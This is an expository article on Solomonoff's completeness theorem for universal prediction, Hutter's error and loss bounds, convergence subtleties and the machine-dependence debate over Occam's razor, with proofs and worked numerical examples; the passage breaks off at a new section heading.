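# Solomonoff's completeness theorem and Hutter's loss bounds for universal prediction

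## What did Solomonoff prove in 1978, and why is it true?

Solomonoff's completeness theorem is a result in algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) published the theorem in 1978. It concerns a single predictor that averages over all computable hypotheses, giving simpler ones more weight. On data from any computable source, the expected sum of the squared errors in this predictor's probabilities is finite, however long the data run, and it is small when a short program describes the source. From the early 2000s, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the result to larger alphabets and other measures of error.

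### Environments, hypotheses and the universal mixture

In sequence prediction, symbols arrive one at a time, and before each one the predictor assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. A daily record of rain or no rain is a simple example of such a sequence. The symbols below are bits, except where a larger alphabet matters.

An unknown probability distribution μ, called the environment, generates the sequence. The probability that the sequence begins with the string x is μ(x), so the probability that a 1 follows x is μ(1|x) = μ(x1)/μ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. The theorem assumes that μ is computable, meaning that some program can calculate μ(x) to any accuracy for any x. One example is a coin that lands heads a third of the time. Another is the environment that generates the binary digits of π, which gives the correct next digit probability 1.

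The Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes μ on a fixed universal Turing machine (the reference machine), which is in effect a programming language. "Self-delimiting" means that no valid program is the beginning of another. Because of that restriction, the values 2^(−K(μ)) add up to at most 1 over all hypotheses μ, so they can serve as prior weights, which are the shares of belief the hypotheses get before any data.

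The obvious plan is to list all computable environments, weight them and average. It breaks down at the listing, because no procedure can separate the programs that compute a genuine distribution from those that get stuck on some string. The way round this is to admit defective hypotheses. A semimeasure ν is a probability assignment in which the continuations of a string may add up to less than the string itself, so that ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x). Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, reads the missing share as the chance that a random process prints x and then hangs forever. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its values from below without ever knowing how close it has come. A program can list all semimeasures of this kind, and their weighted average is the universal mixture:

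M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν.

M predicts by conditioning on the data so far, so after the string x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(1|x) = M(x1)/M(x). The weight of a hypothesis ν after x is its prior weight times ν(x)/M(x), so hypotheses that gave the data a high probability gain weight relative to the others. M is lower semicomputable but not computable.

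Solomonoff came to the idea differently, by defining the probability of a string through the programs that print it. Grace Solomonoff (2026) recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that he did this in a 1960 report and two 1964 papers. Each program of length L contributes 2^(−L), and the total is the chance that a universal machine, fed with coin flips, produces output that begins with the string. In a 1970 survey with Alexander Zvonkin, Leonid Levin formalized this definition using semimeasures and showed that Solomonoff's quantity agrees with the mixture up to a constant factor.

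### The theorem and its two constants

For every computable environment μ,

Σ E[(M(1|x) − μ(1|x))²] ≤ ½ · K(μ) · ln 2 + constant.

The sum runs over all time steps, x is the string observed before each step, and E is the average over the sequences that μ generates. The right-hand side does not depend on how many symbols the predictor receives.

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) gives the bound with the factor ½, while Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives a bound of ln(1/w), which equals K(μ) · ln 2 for a prior weight w = 2^(−K(μ)). The first bound applies to the squared error on one symbol only, and the second applies to the sum of the squared errors on all symbols. With two symbols whose probabilities sum to 1, a predictor that puts 0.1 too much on a 1 puts 0.1 too little on a 0,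 so the sum is exactly double the error on one symbol.

The additive constant depends on the definition of M. If the weights are exactly 2^(−K(ν)), as in the formula above, there is no constant. Solomonoff's definition through random programs matches that mixture only up to a factor, whose logarithm adds a term to the bound that is the same for every μ. Solomonoff preferred to rescale M so that its two predictions sum to 1 at every step, and he argued in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that the constant is much larger without rescaling. Rescaling can only raise the probability of a string, which helps the bound, but the rescaled mixture is no longer lower semicomputable.

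### The proof in four steps

Let w = 2^(−K(μ)) be the prior weight of the true environment. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w · μ(x). Therefore

M(x) ≥ w · μ(x) for every string x.

This property is called dominance, and the proof uses no other property of M. Solomonoff credits dominance to Levin in the abstract of the 1978 paper, which he reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*.

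The proof then uses relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Over strings of length n it is D = E[ln(μ(x)/M(x))], the expected logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predictor's. Dominance caps this ratio at 1/w for every string, so D is at most ln(1/w) = K(μ) · ln 2 for every n.

The third step splits the total, D, into one term per prediction. This works because the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each conditional on the symbols before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Each term is the expected relative entropy between μ's and M's probabilities for the next symbol. Every term is at least zero, and their sum is under K(μ) · ln 2.

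The last step is to replace relative entropy with squared error. If the true probability of a 1 is p and the predictor says q, the relative entropy of that single prediction is at least 2(p − q)² by Pinsker's inequality. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the relative entropy is 0.0204, just above the lower bound of 0.02. Summing over all steps gives 2 · Σ E[(p − q)²] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2, which is the theorem.

The inequality requires probabilities that sum to 1, but M's two predictions may sum to less. Milovanov fills this gap by adding the missing probability to the prediction for 0. The prediction for 1 is unchanged and no string loses probability, so dominance still holds.

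A mixture that gives weight ½ to "always 1" and ½ to a fair coin illustrates the bound when the truth is "always 1". The mixture's error on the first symbol is 1/4, then 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on, roughly halving each time. The relative entropies of the successive predictions add up to exactly ln 2 = 0.693, the maximum the proof allows for a weight of ½. The squared errors add up to only about 0.105, against a bound of 0.347. The first three steps of the proof hold with equality here, so the whole gap comes from Pinsker's inequality.

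### What a 100-bit environment costs

Suppose the shortest program for μ is 100 bits long. The total expected squared error is then at most 100 · ln 2 = 69.3 when summed over both symbols, and at most 34.66 for one symbol. Each step at which the predicted probability of a 1 is off by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the one-symbol total, so the expected number of such steps in the whole infinite sequence is at most about 3,466.

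A bound on the expected number of errors still allows many more errors with small probability. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 100 times its mean with probability at most 1%, so in the 100-bit case, the predicted probability is off by 0.1 or more on at most about 347,000 steps, with 99% confidence. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, proved a much stronger bound for a related measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum over symbols of the squared difference between the square roots of the true and predicted probabilities. The chance that its total over all time exceeds ln(1/w) + c is at most e^(−c/2). In the 100-bit case, the total therefore stays below 69.3 + 9.2 = 78.5 with 99% confidence. Each step where the predicted probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this total, so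 there are fewer than about 7,900 such steps.

The tail is heavier for relative entropy itself. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2018), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, total relative entropy is at most e · ln(6/δ) · (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)). For 100 bits and δ = 1%, this is roughly 1,300, compared with 6,931 from Markov's inequality. They also showed that the form of the bound is close to the best possible. Their example is a mixture that contains both a fair coin and "always 1", where the true source is the fair coin but the sequence happens to start with a long run of 1s. During the run, the mixture puts almost all its weight on "always 1", and being nearly certain of a wrong hypothesis adds much more to relative entropy than to squared error.

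### Convergence without a date

If the expected total of the squared errors is finite, then the total itself is finite with probability one. When the total is finite, the squared errors shrink to zero, so M(1|x) − μ(1|x) tends to zero with probability one. Hutter calls the finite expected total "convergence in mean sum" and points out that it is stronger than convergence with probability one, which can be arbitrarily slow.

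The difference between M's and μ's probabilities tends to zero for every possible next symbol, but their ratio does not always tend to 1. Peter Gács showed that M's probability divided by μ's tends to 1 with probability one for the symbol that actually occurs (on-sequence). For symbols that do not occur (off-sequence), the ratio can grow without limit. Hutter and Muchnik give an example in which the environment produces a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³), and so has about a 45% chance of never producing a 1. Along the sequence of zeros, M assigns a 1 at step n a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), which is at least of the order of 1/n² because a program can specify n in about 2 log n bits. M therefore overstates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least as fast as n, even though both probabilities go to zero.

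The theorem does not give a time after which the errors are over. Consider an environment that emits zeros until step n and ones from then on. If n is ten to the power of a billion, a short program still describes the environment, so K(μ) is small. When the switch comes, M will be nearly certain of another zero, and its error will be close to 1. The bound covers this error but does not show when it will occur. Solomonoff noted a version of this problem. A system that has answered many questions about algebra will do badly when the questions turn to linguistics. The theorem allows for the new errors because an environment that covers both subjects has a longer description, and so a larger bound.

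He also wrote in the same paper that the errors in individual bits must decrease faster than 1/n. That is true if the expected squared errors fall steadily, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Their total can be finite even if they keep spiking above 1/n, provided the spikes become rare enough. The predictor also cannot check how much of the total error allowed by the theorem has already occurred, because the errors depend on the unknown μ. Lattimore and colleagues construct upper estimates of the current error from the data, but these also require the prior weight of the true environment, which is known in advance only in special cases such as a finite class with equal weights.

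### Probability one and the single random sequence

A statement that holds with probability one can have exceptions, provided that their total probability is zero. Under a fair coin every individual infinite sequence has probability zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular one. Ideally, M would converge on every sequence that looks as if it came from μ. The standard definition of such a sequence is that it is Martin-Löf random for μ, meaning that it passes every effective statistical test for μ, such as having the right long-run frequencies. Levin found an equivalent condition using the mixture M, which is that for some constant c, M's probability for the sequence's first n symbols is at most c times μ's for every n. Such sequences have total probability one under μ.

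Hutter and Muchnik report an error in a standard textbook's proof, printed by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, that M converges on all sequences that are random in this sense. The result seemed natural because M itself defines this notion of randomness. It is hard to prove because M's predictions are ratios of two numbers that a program can approach only from below. The sequences on which M fails to converge have probability zero, but there may be no effective test that detects them all.

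Hutter and Muchnik built a counterexample with the fair coin as the true environment. From any universal mixture M, they define a sequence α bit by bit. The nth bit is 0 if appending 0 gives a string whose probability under M is at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. M never gives a prefix of α a higher probability than the coin does, so α is Martin-Löf random. It is roughly the first random sequence in dictionary order, with 0 before 1. No program computes α, but a program can approach it from the left, with guesses that only move later in this order.

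Let ν be the fair coin restricted to sequences that come before α. As the guesses for α move right, the resulting estimates of ν can only grow, so ν is a lower semicomputable semimeasure and can be included in a universal mixture. Its predictions along α are bad. If α's next bit is 0, any sequence that shares α's past and continues with 1 lies after α, where ν is zero, so ν predicts the 0 with probability 1 instead of the correct ½.

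The last step is to mix ν with M, giving ν enough weight that the mixture has the same fault. Let M′ be 8/9 of ν plus 1/9 of M. M′ still dominates every hypothesis, so it is universal too. Wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, which happens at about a quarter of all positions, ν's probability for the string so far is at least half the coin's, and M's is too small to outweigh it. At each of these steps, however long the sequence runs, M′ gives the coming 0 a probability of at least 2/3. Milovanov's shorter version replaces α with Chaitin's number, the probability that a random program halts.

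Putting a weight of 8/9 on a hypothesis designed to fail may look contrived, but Hutter and Muchnik's other proof removes most of this objection. It shows that any universal mixture either fails on its own α or can be made to fail by mixing in an arbitrarily small amount of another semimeasure, though it does not show which. The defect is harmless in practice, because a fair coin has probability zero of producing α, and all the bounds above still hold.

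It was still open in 2006 whether every universal semimeasure (any lower semicomputable one that dominates all the others) has such a sequence. In their 2013 paper *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved, according to Milovanov, that convergence fails for "a wide class" of them, though they did not prove it for all. Hutter and Muchnik expected that any exception would need special additional structure.

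Other predictors do converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence. One is Hutter and Muchnik's W, a mixture over a smaller class of hypotheses. This class contains all computable measures but admits a defective hypothesis only if it loses almost no probability up to some length and assigns zero to all longer strings. The admitted defective hypotheses drop out one after another as the data grow, and problematic ones like ν are excluded from the start. However, W has a weaker bound than M because its weights fall off exponentially along a list of the hypotheses. For an environment in millionth place, M's bound corresponds to about 40 bits at most, up to a constant, and W's to about a million.

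At each step, Milovanov's predictor picks the computable measure Q that minimises 3K(Q) − log Q(x), a trade-off between the simplicity of Q and its fit to the data, and predicts with Q alone instead of averaging. If the sequence is random for μ, only finitely many measures are simple enough to be chosen over μ. Those for which the sequence is not random fit worse and worse until the predictor stops choosing them, and the rest agree with μ in the limit, by a theorem of Vladimir Vovk. The expected total of squared errors is again finite, but the proven bound is of order K · 2^(1.5K). For K = 100 that is about 10^47, compared with 35 from Solomonoff's theorem. Milovanov knows of no sequence that forces so many changes of hypothesis, and hopes for a much smaller bound.

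## How much worse are decisions based on the mixture than decisions based on the truth?

Solomonoff's theorem limits the errors in the mixture's probabilities. But people usually use forecasts to make decisions, and a small change in a probability can change the decision. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.49 and the predictor's is 0.51, the best guess is 0, but the predictor guesses 1. When the true probability approaches ½, the two guesses can disagree infinitely often even though the predictor's probability converges to the true one.

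Such a flip adds only 0.02 to the expected number of errors, because the predictor's guess is wrong with probability 0.51 instead of 0.49. A larger increase requires a larger error in the probability, and the theorem limits those. Hutter turned this observation into error bounds for bits in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, and *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extended them to any finite alphabet. Writing each letter as a block of bits would not have been enough, because the predictor would have to guess the whole block before seeing any of it.

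### Counting wrong guesses

The yardstick is the informed predictor, which knows μ and always guesses the symbol with the highest true probability. No other predictor makes fewer errors on average. Its rival guesses the most probable symbol under a Bayesian mixture ξ, a weighted average of all the hypotheses in some class (M is one example). Let E be the informed predictor's expected number of errors in the first n steps, and let S be the expected total squared error in ξ's probabilities, summed over all symbols. As before, S is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of μ. The mixture's extra errors, called its regret, then satisfy

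regret ≤ S + √(4ES + S²) ≤ 2S + 2√(ES).

The proof concerns only steps where the two guesses differ. Suppose the informed predictor's guess has true probability a and the mixture's guess has true probability b, so that the mixture's extra chance of error is a − b. The mixture gives its own guess at least as much probability as the informed predictor's guess, so its probabilities must be wrong by enough to close the gap between a and b. The smallest squared error that closes it is (a − b)²/2, which occurs when the mixture gives both symbols the midpoint probability (a + b)/2. If the squared error on a step is s, the extra chance of error is therefore at most √(2s).

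Let Q be the expected number of disagreements. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the regret is at most √(2QS). When the guesses differ, at most one of them can be right, so Q cannot exceed the two predictors' combined errors, which are 2E plus the regret. Substituting this sum for Q gives a quadratic inequality in the regret, and solving it yields the bound.

Hutter gives the example of a dealer with two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with the colours reversed. The dealer chooses which die to throw by a hidden rule, such as whether the next digit of π is a 7. A player who knows the rule guesses wrong a third of the time, or about 333,333 times in a million throws. If the environment takes 100 bits to describe, the bound implies that a player using the mixture makes at most about 9,750 more errors than that.

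A much lower bound holds in this game because the probabilities are never close to ½. The mixture backs the wrong colour only when its probability is off by at least 1/6, which adds at least 1/36 to a one-symbol total of at most 34.66. The expected number of such rounds is therefore at most about 1,250. Each adds a third of an error on average, so the regret is at most about 416 errors, however long the game lasts. If a bet costs $3 and a correct guess returns $5, a player who knows the true probabilities earns 33 cents a round on average. A player using the mixture falls at most $2,080 behind on average, and so has a positive expected total after about 6,240 rounds. Hutter's general formula for such games, which does not use the gap around ½, gives about 22,900 rounds.

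For deterministic environments, a simpler and sharper bound holds: the mixture makes at most log₂(1/w) wrong guesses. With universal weights, log₂(1/w) equals K(μ), so a sequence with a 100-bit program causes at most 100 wrong guesses. The bound holds because the mixture guesses wrong only when it gives the true symbol a probability of at most ½, so each wrong guess at least halves its probability for the whole string. By dominance, that probability never falls below w. No deterministic predictor can improve on this bound for every class of sequences. If all 2^n strings of length n are possible, the predictor is wrong at every step on one of them.

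*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that on a deterministic sequence, the shortfalls 1 − M(true symbol) add up, without squaring, to at most K(μ) · ln 2. If K(μ) is 100 bits, a predictor that draws its guesses at random from M's probabilities would make at most 69.3 errors on average.

### From a probability to an action

Counting errors treats all mistakes alike, whereas getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Hutter uses this table of losses:

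| Loss | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If the probability of rain is p, the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.2p and the sunglasses have an expected loss of p. The umbrella is the better choice when p is above 1/8, even if a dry day is more likely. Suppose the true chance of rain is 12% and the forecast is 13%. A person who trusts the forecast takes the umbrella, which has a true expected loss of 0.124, compared with 0.120 for the sunglasses. In general, the extra expected loss on one step is at most the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities.

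The informed predictor now chooses the action with the smallest expected loss under μ, and the mixture predictor does the same under ξ. For losses between 0 and 1, Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, proved that

regret ≤ 2D + 2√(L·D),

where L is the informed predictor's total expected loss and D is the total relative entropy, which is at most ln(1/w).

The proof starts with an inequality for a single step. For any positive number A, the mixture's expected loss is at most (1 + A) times the informed predictor's, plus (2 + 1/A) times the relative entropy of that step. Summing over all steps gives a regret of at most A·L + (2 + 1/A)·D, where L is the informed predictor's total expected loss and D is the total relative entropy. Setting A = √(D/L) minimizes this expression and gives the bound. Hutter also states a slightly tighter bound, D + √(4LD + D²),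 but part of its proof relies on numerical checks.

The loss bound can fail if squared error S replaces relative entropy D. Suppose that wrongly guessing 1 gives a loss of 0.1, wrongly guessing 0 gives a loss of 1, and the next bit is certain to be 0. If the mixture gives 1 a probability of 0.1, guessing 1 has an expected loss of 0.09 under the mixture, and guessing 0 has an expected loss of 0.1. A predictor that uses the mixture therefore guesses 1 and loses 0.1. S is 0.02, so the bound with S would allow a loss of 0.04. D is about 0.105, so the bound with D allows about 0.21.

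In a 100-bit environment, D is at most 69.3. If the informed predictor loses 300,000 over a million steps, the regret is at most 2 · 69.3 + 2√(300,000 · 69.3), or about 9,260. That is under 0.01 per step and about 3% of the loss that is unavoidable even with full knowledge of μ. An earlier bound by Neri Merhav and Meir Feder, √(2nD), gives about 11,770. It depends on the number of steps, n, and not on the informed predictor's loss, L. If the informed predictor loses only 1,000, their bound therefore stays at 11,770, while Hutter's falls to about 665. Merhav and Feder's bound is tighter when the informed predictor loses more than about half a unit per step, but by a factor of at most √2.

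In *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, Hutter (2001) lets the loss table change at every step and depend on the history. The losses must be bounded, but rescaling extends the result to any bounded range. The proof also requires that actions have no effect on what happens next.

### Could another predictor do better?

Some environments attain the error bound exactly. One example is a sequence of 1,000 coin tosses in which one side always has probability 0.55, but the favoured side can change from toss to toss in any of 2^1000 patterns. If all patterns have equal weight, past tosses give no information about later ones, and the mixture assigns each side probability ½ every time. If the predictor using the mixture breaks ties by guessing 0 and the favoured side is always 1, its expected number of errors is 550, compared with 450 for the informed predictor. With S = 5 and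 E = 450, the bound on the difference, S + √(4ES + S²), is exactly 100.

Other predictors have this problem too. Any predictor makes 500 errors on average over all the patterns, so its regret is 50 or more for at least one pattern. Hutter did not know whether the remaining factor-of-two gap could be closed.

The example shows that the bound is tight in S, but a user knows only the prior weight in advance. With 2^1000 equally weighted patterns, ln(1/w) is 693, and the bound becomes about 2,000 extra errors, which is useless for only 1,000 tosses. Hutter gives a second example with only two hypotheses, whose probabilities lie on either side of ½ and slowly approach it. The regret there is within a factor of about ln n of √(E · ln(1/w)), so the square root is also nearly unavoidable in a bound based on the weight.

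The mixture is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no predictor does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. A predictor's expected loss under ξ is the average of its expected losses in all the environments, weighted by the prior. The mixture predictor minimises this average, so no predictor can improve on it in one environment without doing worse in another. The result covers errors, bounded losses, squared error and relative entropy, but not the sum of absolute errors in the probabilities.

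This is a modest form of optimality, as Hutter says, because every choice of positive weights produces a Pareto-optimal mixture. He argues separately for preferring weights of 2^(−K). The same averaging also limits what a predictor can gain by departing from the mixture. Accepting one extra unit of loss in an environment of weight 2^(−20) can reduce the loss in one of weight 2^(−10) by at most about a thousandth of a unit, whereas accepting an extra unit in the simpler environment could reduce the loss in the more complex one by up to 1,024 units.

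### Which hypotheses the class must contain

None of these bounds depends on computability. Dominance is the only property of ξ the proofs use, so the bounds hold for any countable class that contains μ, with ln(1/w) as the penalty for not knowing which hypothesis is true. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, that penalty is 6.9 instead of 69.3, and the bound on regret in the million-step example falls from about 9,260 to about 2,890.

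The bounds also cover some environments outside the class. If a coin toss decides at the start which of two hypotheses generates all the data, the mixture also dominates the resulting blend, with a weight at least as large as the smaller of the two hypotheses' weights. More generally, if the class contains a hypothesis whose relative entropy from μ stays below c, then D is at most ln(1/w) + c, where w is that hypothesis's weight. Over long periods, this helps only if the hypothesis is very close to μ. For example, the relative entropy between a fair coin and one with bias 0.51 grows by about 0.0002 per toss and reaches about 200 after a million tosses.

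Being close to the mixture is a weaker property than dominance. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study predictors, such as neural networks, that only approximate a mixture ξ. They assume that the relative entropy from ξ to the predictor is at most η bits. The extra squared error is then at most of order η when averaged over environments according to the prior, but it can be of order η/w in a single environment with prior weight w. To show this, they take a string that has a probability of, say, one in a million under the mixture, and replace the 10,000 predictions after it with ½. This change adds at most 0.01 bits to the relative entropy, but it produces a total squared error of 5,000 in a deterministic environment that begins with the string.

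A coin with unknown bias raises a different difficulty. The natural class has a hypothesis for every bias between 0 and 1, and a smooth prior gives each single bias a weight of zero, so ln(1/w) is infinite. What rescues the argument is that n tosses cannot distinguish biases closer together than about 1/√n. All the hypotheses in a neighbourhood of that width predict almost equally well, and their combined weight is of order 1/√n, whose negative logarithm is ½ · ln n. With d unknown parameters, the same reasoning gives (d/2) · ln n. For smooth classes, Hutter's bound is

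D ≤ ln(1/w) + (d/2) · ln(n/2π) + ½ · ln det J + a term that vanishes,

where w is now the prior density at the true parameters and J is the average Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring parameters.

For a fair coin and a uniform prior, this comes to about 6.7 after a million tosses and 13.6 after a trillion. D now grows without limit, but so slowly that the regret per step still goes to zero. A discrete mixture that gives the exact bias a weight of 2^(−100) has a fixed bound of 69.3, which is the lower of the two only after more than 10^60 tosses. Both kinds of bound hold for M, because the continuous mixture with a uniform prior is itself computable and so is one of M's hypotheses, though its description length adds to the bound.

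### Guarantees without a true environment

Prediction with expert advice, a form of online learning, makes no assumption about where the data come from. The learner sees the predictions of a pool of experts before each step, and afterwards compares its total loss with the best expert's. A bound on the difference must hold for every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary.

Under logarithmic loss, a predictor's loss on each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurs, so the Bayesian mixture ξ has total loss −ln ξ(x) on a string x. If each hypothesis ν is treated as an expert with prior weight w, then ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x), so the mixture's total loss exceeds that of ν by at most ln(1/w) on every string. The expected regret against μ, when μ generates the string, is exactly D, so taking the expectation of this inequality with ν = μ gives the bound on D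 at the core of Solomonoff's theorem.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that we don't need to assume nature is computable if we only want to predict nearly as well as every computable predictor. A predictor with a 100-bit description can never beat a universal mixture by more than 100 bits of logarithmic loss, whatever source generates the data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, replace the description length in this bound with the information that the predictor's code shares with the data, so a predictor can beat the mixture by a wide margin only if its code already contained a lot of information about the data.

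*Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) explains that, under logarithmic loss, a mixture minimises the average regret for a given prior. Normalised maximum likelihood, whenever it exists, minimises the largest regret over all sequences, so even under this loss a mixture is not always the best choice for the worst case.

When loss is the number of wrong guesses, no deterministic predictor can offer a useful guarantee on every sequence. An adversary who knows the predictor can always produce the opposite of the predicted bit, so the predictor makes n errors in n guesses. One of the two experts "always 0" and "always 1" makes at most n/2 errors on the same sequence, so the regret is at least n/2. Hutter's bound does not contradict this, because it averages over sequences drawn from an environment in the class.

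Learners in this field randomise their choices to protect against the adversary. The standard method, exponential weights, multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−γ · loss) after every step. This is Bayes' rule when the loss is logarithmic and γ = 1. In the version in *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017), the learner follows an expert drawn at random according to the weights. Its expected regret over these random draws is at most 4√(T · ln N) for N experts and T steps. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) recounts Vovk's result that regret can stay constant, as it does with logarithmic loss, only if the loss satisfies a condition called mixability. The number of wrong guesses does not satisfy this condition.

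Hutter compares his own bound with an expert bound of 2.8 · ln N + 4√(L · ln N), where L is the best expert's loss. For 1,000 experts and a best loss of 300,000, the expert bound is about 5,780, twice the 2,890 that his bound gives for 1,000 equally weighted environments. Later work improved the constants in the expert bound.

Hutter's bound compares the mixture with the best predictor possible, not just the best in a pool, and requires no randomisation. But it assumes that μ is in the class or near it, and it bounds only the average regret. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, give a version that holds with probability 1 − δ, with regret per step of order 1/√(Tδ). For 100 bits, a million steps and 99% confidence, their formula gives a regret of about 0.17 per step, compared with 0.009 for the bound on the average.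 They also prove that no bound based on D alone can depend on δ much more favourably.

Besides the bound on D, dominance also gives a bound on regret that holds with high probability. The same proof can use Hutter and Muchnik's result that the total Hellinger distance has an exponentially small probability of being large. The regret per step is then below 0.025 with 99% confidence, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

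For binary guesses, a learner can get most of both guarantees by using the informed predictors of all environments in a finite class as its experts. If μ is in the class, its informed predictor is one of the experts, so the expert bound also limits the expected regret against it. If μ is not in the class, the bound still limits the learner's regret against the best expert on whatever sequence occurs. However, the regret bound is about twice as large, and the learner's actions depend partly on chance.

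## Does the theorem justify Occam's razor, if the machine is a free choice and the predictor cannot be computed?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Solomonoff's theorem seems to support it, because the theorem's bound is lowest for sources with short programs. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and no program can compute the predictor.

### What a change of machine costs

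A universal machine can run another machine's programs once it has an interpreter for them. Changing the reference machine therefore changes K(μ) by at most the length of an interpreter, which is the same for every μ. This result is called the invariance theorem. If a change of machine adds 1,000 bits to K(μ), it adds 1,000 · ln 2 ≈ 693 to the bound on total squared error. In the 100-bit example, the bound on the expected number of steps where the predicted probability is off by 0.1 or more rises from about 3,466 to about 38,100.

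The extra errors can happen. We can build a new machine from an ordinary one as follows. On the new machine, a program of n ones followed by a zero, with n between 0 and 999, stands for the hypothesis "n zeros, then ones forever". If a program begins with 1,000 ones, the new machine runs the rest of the program as the old machine would. The new machine is universal, and K is 1,000 bits higher than on the old machine for every hypothesis other than these 1,000.

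Suppose the data are all zeros. After n zeros, the hypothesis that the ones start now has prior weight 2^(−(n+1)), and all the hypotheses that predict another zero have less weight in total. The mixture therefore wrongly guesses 1 at each of the first 1,000 steps, and its squared errors add up to at least 500. After that, the data have ruled out the whole list, and the predictions match those of the old machine exactly.

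A predictor incurs this penalty only once, so it matters less as the data grow, though an agent that acts on the predictions may never recover from it. But the list could just as well have had a billion entries. Sterkenburg draws the same distinction. For two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol of a growing sequence converge, but if we choose the machines after fixing the sequence, its two complexities can differ by any amount. We can even choose a machine that gives a particular μ a one-bit program.

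Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, connects such machines with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. Which of the two is simpler depends on the words the language treats as basic. Neth sees nothing in the theory that favours a natural machine over a "gruesome" one.

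Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter reply in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the choice matters only for short sequences. They suggest putting prior knowledge (in the extreme case, all of science) in front of the data, so that the sequence is never short. This works for the machine above if the prior knowledge contains a 1 in a place that rules out the list, or if it is long enough.

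Long experience does not protect a user whose machine was chosen with the present moment in mind. Suppose the prior knowledge is n symbols long. Let ν be the semimeasure that agrees with M on all strings up to length n and afterwards predicts only zeros. A mixture of 8/9 ν and 1/9 M is universal, and after any n symbols, ν still has 8/9 of the weight. The mixture then predicts a zero with a probability of at least 8/9, even if the prior knowledge supports a different prediction. Long experience does protect a user whose machine was fixed without regard to when the experience would end, but it doesn't determine which machine to fix.

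Solomonoff accepted subjectivity as a property of his method, and wrote that good predictions usually require a different universal distribution for each problem domain. On this view, users express what they already know through their choice of machine. That is a reasonable way to use the theory, but then the theorem cannot justify the choice.

One might also use data to choose the machine. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, puts a prior over all universal machines and updates it on a set of earlier sequences. The average excess error per sequence goes to zero as the set grows. Young also proves that the resulting predictors are exactly the ordinary universal mixtures, so choosing a prior over machines amounts to choosing a machine.

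### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's search for a universal formal rule of induction. It applies to any predictor p that a program can compute. Another program can build a sequence one bit at a time by computing the probability p gives to a 1, then making the next bit a 1 if that probability is below ½ and a 0 otherwise. The sequence is therefore computable, but p never gives the actual next bit a probability above ½, so its squared error is at least ¼ at every step and the total is infinite.

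If p treats every bit as a fair coin toss, the construction produces 000000 and so on. Laplace's rule estimates the probability of a 1 as (ones so far + 1)/(bits so far + 2), and the construction then produces 010101 and so on. Better predictors fail on less obvious sequences, but each fails on some sequence only slightly more complex than the predictor, because the program for the sequence is the program for p plus a few lines. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* examines the hope that a simple computable predictor might be universal at least over large sets of simple sequences. That hope is limited because a predictor needs a program of roughly n bits to succeed on every sequence of complexity up to n bits.

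M converges on every computable sequence, so no program can compute M's predictions. Solomonoff summarized this by saying that any device as accurate as his must be incomputable.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approach M's predictions from below, even though M's probabilities for strings are lower semicomputable. Suppose such a program existed. We could then build a sequence by writing ones until the program confirms that M gives the next 1 a probability above ½, writing a 0 instead, and repeating the process. The program always confirms this eventually, because a sequence that continues with ones forever is computable and M converges on it. The sequence with the inserted zeros is therefore computable too. But M gives each inserted zero a probability below ½, so it does not converge on this sequence, which contradicts the theorem.

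### Three kinds of approximation

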